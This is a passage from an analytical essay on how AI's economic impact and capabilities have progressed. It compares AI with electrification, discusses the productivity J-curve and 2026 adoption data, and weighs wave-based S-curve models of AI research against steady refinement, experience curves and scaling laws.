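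Electricity was only one of the shared causes. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade before, so firms had new reasons to save labour and keep experienced workers. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these changes with electrification. The gains from electrification also differed greatly between countries, so the American case is a poor guide to how large an AI surge would be, though a better guide to why one might arrive late.

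### The productivity J-curve

Firms that reorganise around a new technology spend money long before they see results, and national statistics miss much of what that money buys. The statistics count a new computer as an investment but mostly leave out the months staff spend redesigning a process around it, even though the new process is valuable to the firm. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) show in *The Productivity J-Curve* how this can make measured productivity dip at first and then rise faster than actual productivity, in a J-shaped path.

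A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, who each make one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around AI.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Goods made | Official productivity | Productivity with the hidden asset counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
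| 3 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

In years 1 and 2, statisticians see 100 workers making 90 units, so productivity seems to have fallen by 10%. But ten of those workers are building an asset instead of making 10 units a year. If that work counted as 10 units of output a year, productivity would not have fallen.

In year 3 everyone goes back to making goods, and the new process raises output to 110. Official productivity rises by 22%, from 0.90 to 1.10. This exaggerates the improvement, because the firm is now using a hidden asset that cost 20 units. If the asset has to earn 20% a year to cover its wear and a normal return, 4 of the 110 units go toward that, and productivity has really risen by 6%. In the long run, when firms build such assets at a steady rate, the two errors cancel out.

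Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the hidden assets. When a firm's market value exceeds what its visible assets would cost to replace, they attribute part of the difference to investments that accountants miss. Counting the assets that go with software, computer hardware and research, they estimate that American productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over those 13 years, a modest increase. They found that AI's effects were still small, though growing.

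The method depends on investors being roughly right. In a bubble it would count their excess optimism as hidden capital, so it would be a risky way to measure AI's contribution during the investment boom of 2025 and 2026. The J-curve also makes disappointing figures hard to interpret. Weak productivity growth might mean that firms are reorganising, or that the promise was exaggerated, as the economist Robert Gordon argued about earlier digital technology. Only a later rise in productivity growth can show which explanation was right.

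### Is the category too loose?

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that general-purpose technologies form a meaningful group. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey quote and answer his 2011 objections in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. Field points out that the felt-tipped pen has many uses but little economic importance, while the cotton gin had one use and enormous effects. He also questions whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to support general lessons. He accuses economists of getting the history wrong, since he thinks the steam turbine did more than the dynamo to make commercial electricity possible.

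Bekar and colleagues respond with a more detailed definition. A general-purpose technology must be widely used across most of the economy, although, like the railway, it may do only one kind of job. It starts crude and evolves, develops together with supporting technologies, and makes many other inventions possible, including some that transform society. It must also have no close substitutes, which rules out the felt-tipped pen because other pens do nearly the same job. The cotton gin is consistent with the theory, because specialised inventions can also have large effects. They agree that no single machine, such as the dynamo, was decisive, and they count the whole evolving body of knowledge about generating and distributing power as the technology.

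They admit that the boundary is blurred, but so is the boundary between an industry with a few dominant firms and a competitive one, and economists still find that distinction useful.

This defence saves the category but removes its power to predict. Bekar and colleagues accept lasers as a general-purpose technology, although lasers fitted into existing ways of working and caused no great upheaval. They also deny that the theory implies a slowdown or a surge in productivity. Early models implied these changes only because economists had designed them to. So even if AI is a general-purpose technology, we can't tell from that alone whether or when productivity will surge.

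It is also hard to judge early whether a technology is general-purpose. The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did in 1990, but Bekar and colleagues see no obvious date in between when it began to. Even David and Wright, who find the concept useful, worry that the growing list of examples "may be getting out of hand". Field seems right that the label predicts little. The feedback between a technology and its users is more informative, and researchers can look for it directly in AI.

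### How AI measures up

AI easily meets the criterion of continued improvement. The length of software task that the best models can complete has grown from minutes to many hours within a few years. The theory requires only that improvement continue, whether smoothly or in jumps.

Evidence that AI is pervasive began to appear before chatbots were popular. In *Could Machine Learning Be a General Purpose Technology?* (2023), Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis compared emerging technologies using online job advertisements from the 2010s. They looked for skills that employers wanted across many industries, including for research jobs. Machine learning and related data-science skills fitted this pattern better than the other technologies. However, job advertisements show what employers hope to do, and many of these jobs involved building AI systems rather than using them.

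By 2026 there was much better evidence of actual use. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which a quarter of US businesses use AI, rising to more than 60% in computing and publishing. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. These numbers measure different things, since an employee can use a chatbot at a firm that has no AI system of its own. They suggest that AI is already pervasive in the sense that people in most kinds of business have tried it, though far fewer depend on it.

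Inventions by users are harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. Software can be studied more closely because researchers can count both the work and the finished products. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads.

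A simple example shows how a gap of this size can arise. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times faster, and design, testing and approval take as long as before. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of what it was, so a team can release about 30% more. The shares are invented, and more coding activity isn't quite the same as faster coding. But the example shows why firms would have to change the rest of the process to gain much more, just as factory owners had to move their machines.

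Earlier digital technologies needed similar changes. Agrawal and colleagues describe research on American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Six years later, hospitals without a large local pool of specialist technical workers still had substantially higher costs and little benefit. They also re-examine a survey of 86,879 business sites in 2000. Email and web browsing had spread at least as readily in small towns as in big cities, but internal systems that took expertise to install were more common in the cities. Like email, occasional chatbot use requires little expertise, whereas rebuilding a claims department around AI agents requires much more.

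Agrawal and colleagues left open whether AI was a new general-purpose technology, an extension of computing, part of a broader technology of data science, or none of these. The last option has become hard to defend. Choosing among the other three raises the same problem as deciding whether AI belongs to Perez's fifth revolution or a sixth, and the choice makes little difference to how quickly firms can reorganise.

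### The productivity figures for 2026

Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the latest official quarterly figures. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, or about 0.9% within the quarter. In manufacturing, the annual rate was only 0.3%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports 2.1% growth over the year to the third quarter.

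The annual figure is the better guide because quarterly productivity swings widely and statisticians often revise it. Growth of 2.1% is respectable and close to the American average since the Second World War, but there is no sign yet of growth like that of the 1920s. The official release did not attribute the quarter's growth to AI or to any other cause.

This is roughly what one would expect from the survey data. Suppose the 16% of employees who use AI every day each get 10% more done, and nobody else gains anything. Output per hour would then be 1.6% higher. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is 0.4 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. So the figures are compatible with AI being quite useful to the people who use it most, with AI having done almost nothing, or with a J-curve in which today's reorganisation is hiding part of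 the gain.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. It compares AI with electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, with people and institutions staying in control of the process.

They separate four steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, early users try them, and organisations then change their rules, jobs and habits to suit. Progress at one step does not automatically bring progress at the next. A model that passes a law exam is not yet a product that a law firm can rely on, and a reliable product still has to fit in with courts, clients and insurers.

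AI adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Self-driving cars could handle many ordinary journeys years before companies were willing to remove the safety driver, because rare failures can kill people and developers discover them mainly by driving on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that similar limits apply in medicine, finance and government. If they are right, a better model will not remove most of the delay, because firms and regulators will still need evidence from use, which takes time to collect.

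People can be slow to use new AI capabilities even where they face no such barriers. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had been using reasoning models on a given day before the launch of GPT-5, and that the share had since risen to 7%. The models had been available for months, and trying one took a few clicks. Much of the rise probably came from GPT-5's ability to choose to reason without the user picking a separate model.

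The 2026 figures broadly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Far fewer employees use AI daily than have tried it, the share of companies reporting any effect on profit has stopped growing, and the increase in code has led to a much smaller increase in products. A sceptic could reply that these measures all reflect models that were new or already outdated at the time of the surveys. Agents that can work unaided for a day have not been available long enough to show how they will affect profits.

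### Is AI spreading faster than electricity did?

On the simplest comparison, AI is clearly spreading faster than electricity did. In 1899, sixteen years after electricity first drove factory machinery, electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory drive. Four years after ChatGPT's release, 16% of American employees were using AI every day. The first figure is a share of mechanical power and the second a share of workers, but the gap remains large even if AI's spread is measured from 2012. AI reaches people through computers and networks they already have, whereas factories had to wait for power stations and cables. Makrehchi sees a trend in which each new stage of computing spreads faster than the one before.

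*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The technology had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. But the paper also estimated that AI was assisting with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor point to such figures to argue that counting users exaggerates how far a technology has spread. They have a good point, since a similar measure would have counted a factory as fully electrified once it had replaced its steam engine with one large motor.

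The more serious challenge to the electricity comparison is that AI may be able to do some of the complementary invention itself, whereas a motor could not redesign a factory. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's old databases, draft new procedures, and produce training material for staff. If that work is holding back adoption, better models should shorten the delay as well as increase the eventual gains. Cheaper reorganisation would also help organisations that lack specialists, like the hospitals that struggled with electronic records.

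How much AI can speed up its own adoption depends on why firms are slow to adopt it. AI can cut the cost of planning a reorganisation, but someone still has to approve the plan, answer for mistakes, and persuade staff whose jobs it threatens. AI agents cannot give themselves legal authority to prescribe drugs or sign off accounts. The gap between the code written and the software released suggests that these other steps already matter in software, where AI is strongest. New companies could avoid some of the delay by building their operations around AI from the start, as the new factories of the 1920s did with electricity, but they would still need time to win customers from established firms.

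AI will probably transform some industries much faster than electricity did, and others not much faster. People have taken up the basic tools so quickly that a 40-year delay across the whole economy looks too long to assume. But the evidence to December 2026 does not show that AI has removed the need for slow organisational change. A sustained rise in profits and finished output among ordinary firms, with little extra spending on reorganisation, would be good evidence that it had.

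### Slow spread and the shape of capability growth

None of this settles whether capability itself advances in waves or steadily. For example, two economies could each start with an average output per worker of 100. In one, a breakthrough produces AI that can double a worker's output overnight, but only another tenth of firms adopt it each year. In the other, AI adds 10 points to potential output per worker every year, and every firm uses the latest version immediately. Average output is 110 after one year, 120 after two and 200 after ten in both cases, so an economist with only these figures could not tell the sudden breakthrough from steady refinement.

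The record of electricity could mislead in the opposite direction. Productivity surged in the 1920s, but reliable motors of more than one horsepower had existed since 1885. Someone who used the productivity figures to date the breakthrough would have been more than thirty years too late.

Slow adoption could still affect capability. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that, for many applications, models need experience of real workplaces to keep improving. If so, slow adoption will also slow that improvement. Lower sales would also leave developers with less money for research. But AI companies can use a new model in their own work long before a hospital or a bank does. Capability could therefore pass human level, gradually or in a leap, while most of the economy was still reorganising around much weaker systems.

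## AI research as a series of overlapping S-curves

Half-century waves are too slow to explain anything that has happened within deep learning, but the same idea can work on a shorter timescale. In this version, a new research method brings fast gains, the gains shrink after a few years, and progress continues only because another method has begun to produce its own. Pretraining on ever more text would be one such wave, and reinforcement learning for reasoning would be the next.

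Gains from a new training method can be expected to slow, partly because the compute used for it can't keep growing at its early rate. A new method usually starts with little compute. If it takes 1% of a lab's training compute, the lab can use 30 times as much before the method starts to crowd out everything else. After that, compute for the method can grow only about as fast as the lab's total. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year. So a lab that had scaled the method up thirtyfold in one year could scale it up only about fourfold the next, even if the method worked as well as ever. Gains can also be expected to slow because researchers tend to try the easy improvements first.

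### Paradigms in science and industry

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a paradigm, his term for a framework they don't question. Results that don't fit the paradigm pile up, and eventually some scientists abandon it for another.

The Italian economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea of a paradigm to engineering in *Technological Paradigms and Technological Trajectories* (1982). In AI, a paradigm is a shared basic design and research method within which researchers make many small improvements. Dosi thought a paradigm directs engineers' attention so strongly that they may overlook alternatives, and that nearly all technical work consists of small improvements along a path the paradigm sets. Counting small improvements therefore can't refute the wave view. The dispute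 is over whether those improvements would run out if the paradigm never changed.

In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied the histories of cement, airlines and minicomputers. They found long periods of small improvement and a few sudden leaps in measures such as the output of a cement kiln. Some leaps built on the skills of established firms, while others, usually introduced by newcomers, made those skills obsolete.

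AlexNet was a leap that devalued existing skills, especially years of work on hand-designed image features. The transformer and the reasoning model instead built on what staff at Google and OpenAI, which were already leaders, knew. It is therefore debatable whether AI has had several paradigms since 2012 or one paradigm with several good ideas. People who count waves in AI research rarely say whether they are counting paradigms or ideas within one.

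### Researchers who expect another basic idea

Several well-known AI researchers think the current paradigm won't be enough. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that research now mattered most again. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people do. He added a few days later that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

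Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, wants to replace language models with "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. In January 2025 he predicted that something else would replace the current kind of language model at the centre of AI systems within three to five years.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate what people write, have no real goals, and cannot learn from experience while in use. This surprised some listeners because many supporters of scaling cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods backed by more compute beat human ingenuity.

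François Chollet's view is the easiest to check, because he built a test for it. His ARC puzzles, published in 2019, require the solver to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. For years, scores barely rose as pretrained models grew larger. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%. Chollet accepted this as a real advance and credited it to a new method rather than to scale.

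That result fits the wave view well, but progress on the benchmark's next version fits it less well. Chollet's team released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and argued that scaling alone would not solve it. The best models scored in single digits at first, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 85%, using a more developed form of the same reasoning approach. A third version, built from interactive games without instructions, followed in March 2026, and leading models again started near zero.

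Results in mathematics also count against the stronger claims. The achievements that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions of a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. It is hard to argue that systems that produce such proofs only repeat what people have written. Sutton could answer that reinforcement learning on checkable problems supplies the goal that pretraining lacks.

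Models do worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This supports Sutskever's complaint about generalisation, but the gap may be closing. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that a year earlier every model was clearly below METR's standard for designing evaluations, whereas Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was on the borderline.

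Sutskever's careful version has held up best so far, because current methods have not stalled and something still seems to be missing. It is also the hardest to refute, since he didn't specify what a model would have to do to show that nothing was missing. LeCun's deadline falls between 2028 and 2030. Genewein and colleagues make a weaker claim that is easier to defend. They treat a change of paradigm as one of four routes from human-level AI to something far beyond it, along with more scaling, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves itself. Several of the four could happen at once.

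### How waves add up to a straight line

If AI research does come in waves, one might expect a bumpy chart. Whether the bumps are visible depends on how much the waves overlap. Let the logarithm of capability be a sum of equal logistic curves, one for each new method:

L(t) = σ((t − α)/s) + σ((t − 2α)/s) + σ((t − 3α)/s) + …

The interval between one method and the next is α, and the scale, s, sets how slowly each method delivers its gains. The middle 80% of a method's gains take about 4.4 times s to arrive. Each method eventually adds one unit, and a new method arrives every α, so the average slope is 1/α once the series is under way.

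A logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, where its slope is 1/(4s). If s = α/4, this slope is 1/α, so a single method at its midpoint supplies exactly the average pace. The methods before and after it add about 7% each, for a total of 1.14 times the average. Halfway between two midpoints, the two nearest methods each supply 42% of the average pace and the next two about 1% each, for a total of 0.86. The pace therefore stays within about 14% of its average.

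If each wave rises faster but the spacing between waves stays the same, progress slows more between them. For example, if the time constant s of each logistic curve is one-tenth of the spacing α between midpoints, the pace of progress is 2.5 times the average at a midpoint and 0.13 times the average halfway to the next.

| | s = α/4 | s = α/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the middle 80% of a method's gains | 1.1 intervals | 0.44 intervals |
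| Fastest pace, relative to the average | 1.14 | 2.50 |
| Slowest pace, relative to the average | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Largest distance from a straight line, as a share of one method's total gain | 2% | 18% |

The last row matters most for reading a chart. Suppose a new method arrives every two years and each one eventually multiplies the time horizon by 30. In the first case, the horizon stays within about 8% of a perfect exponential. In the second, it ranges from little more than half the exponential to almost twice it. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody could detect the first pattern in such data, and even the second would take many models to establish.

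Overlapping S-curves and thousands of small, unrelated improvements can both produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so such a line is poor evidence for or against waves. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or only in budget, and suspect that the question is "not one that benchmark curves can settle".

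Even a real change of method can be hard to see. ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* of having seen a reasonable case that scaling up reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Instead, the time horizon's doubling time shortened from roughly 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025, with no very large jump. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The timing makes reasoning a likely cause, but other things also changed in those months.

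Equal, evenly spaced waves are an idealisation. A method that came late or did little would make the line uneven. The two explanations' predictions differ most if new methods stop coming. The next table uses the smooth case, s = α/4, and measures time from the midpoint of the last method.

| Intervals since the last midpoint | Pace if new methods keep coming | Pace if none follows |
|---|---|---|
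| 0 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.07 |

If progress comes from overlapping S-curves and no new method follows the latest one, the chart still looks almost normal at that curve's midpoint, but progress has nearly stopped by the time the next curve would have reached its own. If progress comes from thousands of small improvements, no single missing idea would matter much, and the trend would weaken only if research as a whole did. Two people could therefore agree on all the data in a chart and disagree about how far to extend it. Experiments that train similar models with and without a particular method are better evidence of what causes the trend than the trend itself.

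### Two S-curves fitted to METR's data

Ge and colleagues turned the wave view into a dated forecast in February 2026. They took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted this formula:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here h is the time horizon and d is the model's release date. The curve b(d) is the ability of base models, meaning everything except reasoning, and r(d) is the quality of reasoning training. Both are logistic curves, or sigmoids. For a model that doesn't use reasoning, r is zero and only the base ability counts. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. Because the two parts multiply, reasoning adds more to a model with a stronger base.

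Their theorem concerns a simpler case, a plain product of evenly spaced sigmoids. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. A sigmoid grows at a steady exponential rate long before its midpoint, at half that rate at the midpoint, and hardly at all long afterwards. The growth rate of the whole product is thus roughly the number of technologies that have not yet passed their midpoints. With three technologies, capability grows like e^(3x) at first, then like e^(2x), then like e^x, and then levels off. If there are k technologies with midpoints α apart, Ge and colleagues show that growth between the first midpoint and the last roughly follows

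exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

The growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero at the last midpoint.

The theorem is more pessimistic than the sum of logistic curves above. In that sum, new methods keep starting from zero, which keeps the average pace steady. In the theorem, every technology is already improving from the start, so growth can only slow down. The theorem alone cannot explain why METR's horizons grew faster after 2024, but the fitted formula can, because reasoning begins to contribute only partway through.

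Ge and colleagues also tried replacing the two sigmoids with exponential curves or flexible curves called splines, and tried using a single sigmoid for everything. They measured how far each curve lay from METR's horizons. METR records these in minutes, so the square root of the mean squared error is a curve's typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
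| Base and reasoning, sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The table's comparison, which seems to favour S-curves, isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Only the single sigmoid was fitted directly to minimise the error shown, and it had the lowest error. METR fitted logarithms, which gives a doubling from two minutes to four the same weight as one from two hours to four, whereas an error in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest models. The bottom row shows how little the scores reveal about shape. The two-exponential formula had eight times the error of METR's exponential, even though it includes that exponential as a special case, with the reasoning term set to zero, and could have matched its error if fitted for that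 purpose.

All the errors are also in-sample, meaning that Ge and colleagues tested each curve on the same models they had used to fit it. A formula with more adjustable constants usually does better on such a test, whether or not it predicts the results of new models.

The fit put the midpoint of the base-model curve at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, and the midpoint of the reasoning curve at 6 June 2026. The first date is consistent with the familiar account that gains from pretraining were slowing just as reasoning arrived, but the split between the two curves depended more on their assumed shapes than on the data. Almost every model in the data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and for those models only the product of the two curves is visible, so a better base would look the same as better reasoning.

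The second date has a different weakness. It lay more than six months after the newest model in the data, so the fit estimated a ceiling for reasoning that no model in the data had approached. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects logistic fits for this reason, because tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when only the rising left side of the curve is available. The units are also a problem. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI in the range that includes GPT-4's 4-minute horizon, so part of the growth that the formula attributes to better models may be an effect of the scale.

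### The forecast and the results of November 2026

The single sigmoid failed first, because its ceiling was too low. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, and this curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the curve implied a ceiling below five hours. Less than a month after the paper's date, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and even the bottom of the 95% interval was above the ceiling.

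The two-sigmoid forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattened while METR's curve kept climbing. METR's original trend, which doubled every seven months, gives a task length of about 11 hours by 20 November 2026 when extended from GPT-5. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results that day. According to Faisal, the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both forecasts were too low, and the two-sigmoid forecast would have been further off.

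The exact length is uncertain. METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its old tasks, and Faisal notes that most of the human times for the new, longer tasks are estimates. But in a plateau, new models would stop beating older ones, and errors in the human times would be unlikely to hide that. When ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's trend under different assumptions about human times, the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The trend could still be biased if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

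In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. She extrapolated past growth and added a little in case it had sped up, which required no theory of what was driving progress. By March she thought her prediction was much too low, but it still came closer to the November results than METR's original trend or the two-sigmoid curve did.

Ge and colleagues, however, expected a plateau only if no breakthrough on the scale of reasoning came along, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their account could still hold for either of two reasons. Gains from reasoning may continue for longer than they expected, in which case refitting the same formula would move its midpoint to 2027 or later. Or a new source of growth may have taken over, possibly AI's own contribution to research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports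 METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

The failed forecast does not refute the broader idea that growth depends on new sources of improvement. That idea fits the history of the ARC puzzles, where years of larger pretrained models brought little progress before reasoning brought a lot. But it risks being unfalsifiable, since anyone can credit continued growth to a new wave after the fact. Ge and colleagues avoided this problem by naming the method they expected to run out and the month when the slowdown would begin to show. Few other supporters of the wave view have been willing to do the same.

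## The case for steady refinement

Supporters of steady refinement explain a straight line on a logarithmic chart more simply, as the result of many small improvements. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in January 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, that AI had "gradually but relentlessly been getting a bit more useful every month". Supporters accept that AlexNet and the first reasoning models were important, but they think such systems look like breakthroughs largely because few people remember the slightly worse ones that came before.

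### Forgotten predecessors

The idea that technology advances by steady refinement is older than computers. The American sociologist S. Colum Gilfillan, who studied the history of ships, argued in *The Sociology of Invention* (1935) that an invention like the steamship is a long accumulation of details with no clear beginning or end. People attach one inventor's name to it for convenience.

Abbott Payson Usher, an economic historian at Harvard, gave individuals more credit in *A History of Mechanical Inventions* (1929). In his account, someone notices a problem, the materials for a solution come together, someone has an insight, and others revise the result until it works well. A major invention combines many lesser ones that each went through these stages.

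The economist Nathan Rosenberg stressed the importance of improvements made after an invention appears. In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), he drew on John Enos's research on oil refining, where improving a new process cut costs more than introducing it had. He also cited Samuel Hollander's study of DuPont's rayon factories, where minor technical changes saved more than major ones.

Deep learning's advances built on earlier work that is often forgotten. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design from the 1980s, and other researchers had already trained such networks on graphics chips. The transformer relied on attention, a technique translation researchers had used since 2014.

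But every invention builds on earlier ones, including those that changed performance enormously. Tracing these links can't show how much each step contributed, so the case for steady refinement needs measurements.

### Experience curves

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a formula for how the cost of an aircraft falls as a factory builds more of them:

cost = a · x^(−b)

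Here x is the total number built so far, a is the cost of the first one, and b sets how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the percentage saved per doubling, or 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.322, the learning rate is 20%. If the first aircraft cost $100,000, the second would cost $80,000, the fourth $64,000 and the 1,024th about $10,700. Every doubling saves the same percentage but takes twice as many additional aircraft as the previous doubling, from one for the first doubling to 512 for the tenth.

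In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested this formula and five others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each formula only to data from before a chosen date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's formula did best, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

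The two formulas did almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If total production x grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as e^(−mt), then cost also follows Wright's formula, with b = m/g. For example, if total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by about 7% a year, and we can't tell from the data whether experience or the passage of time is responsible. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's formula was only slightly better, and that the two formulas' errors were usually in the same direction.

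The forecasts were useful but imprecise. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to project that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with error bars running from 3 to 12 cents.

This is good evidence that costs often fall smoothly for decades, but weaker evidence that radical inventions don't matter. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better ways of making a fixed design. Nagy and colleagues covered products whose designs changed a great deal, but they needed at least ten unbroken years of data in the same unit, so their sample was less likely to include technologies that were soon replaced by something quite different.

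### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are AI's closest equivalent to experience curves. They relate a model's error to the resources that went into training it. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found that error fell predictably with more training data in translation, speech recognition, image recognition and language modelling. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that language models followed similar laws as their size, data and compute grew, in some cases by a factor of more than a million. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that labs had been making models too big for the amount of text they trained on. They fitted this formula:

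L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of error. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, or fragment of text, that came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A and B set how much a limited model and limited data add to the loss, while α and β set how quickly those additions shrink as N and D grow.

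Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Later researchers refitted the data and got somewhat different constants. Each row of the table below has ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the row above. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so it rises a hundredfold per row. Wolfe derives this formula in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* from the arithmetic the model does for each token.

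| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.80 | 16.5% |

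Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss above the floor of 1.69. The first increase cuts the total loss by 17%, the second by 10% and the third by 6%. These gains are modest, but a lab can predict them before it pays for the training run.

Steady refinement has produced large gains. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining, with labs doing more or less the same thing at a larger scale. This supports the steady view, though the example begins after the invention of the transformer.

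### Does reinforcement learning scale predictably?

Pretraining laws would be little help in forecasting today's models if the gains from reinforcement learning were erratic. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the problem, a GPU-hour being one hour's use of one AI chip. They fitted an S-curve to the share of unseen mathematics problems that a model solved during training:

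R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

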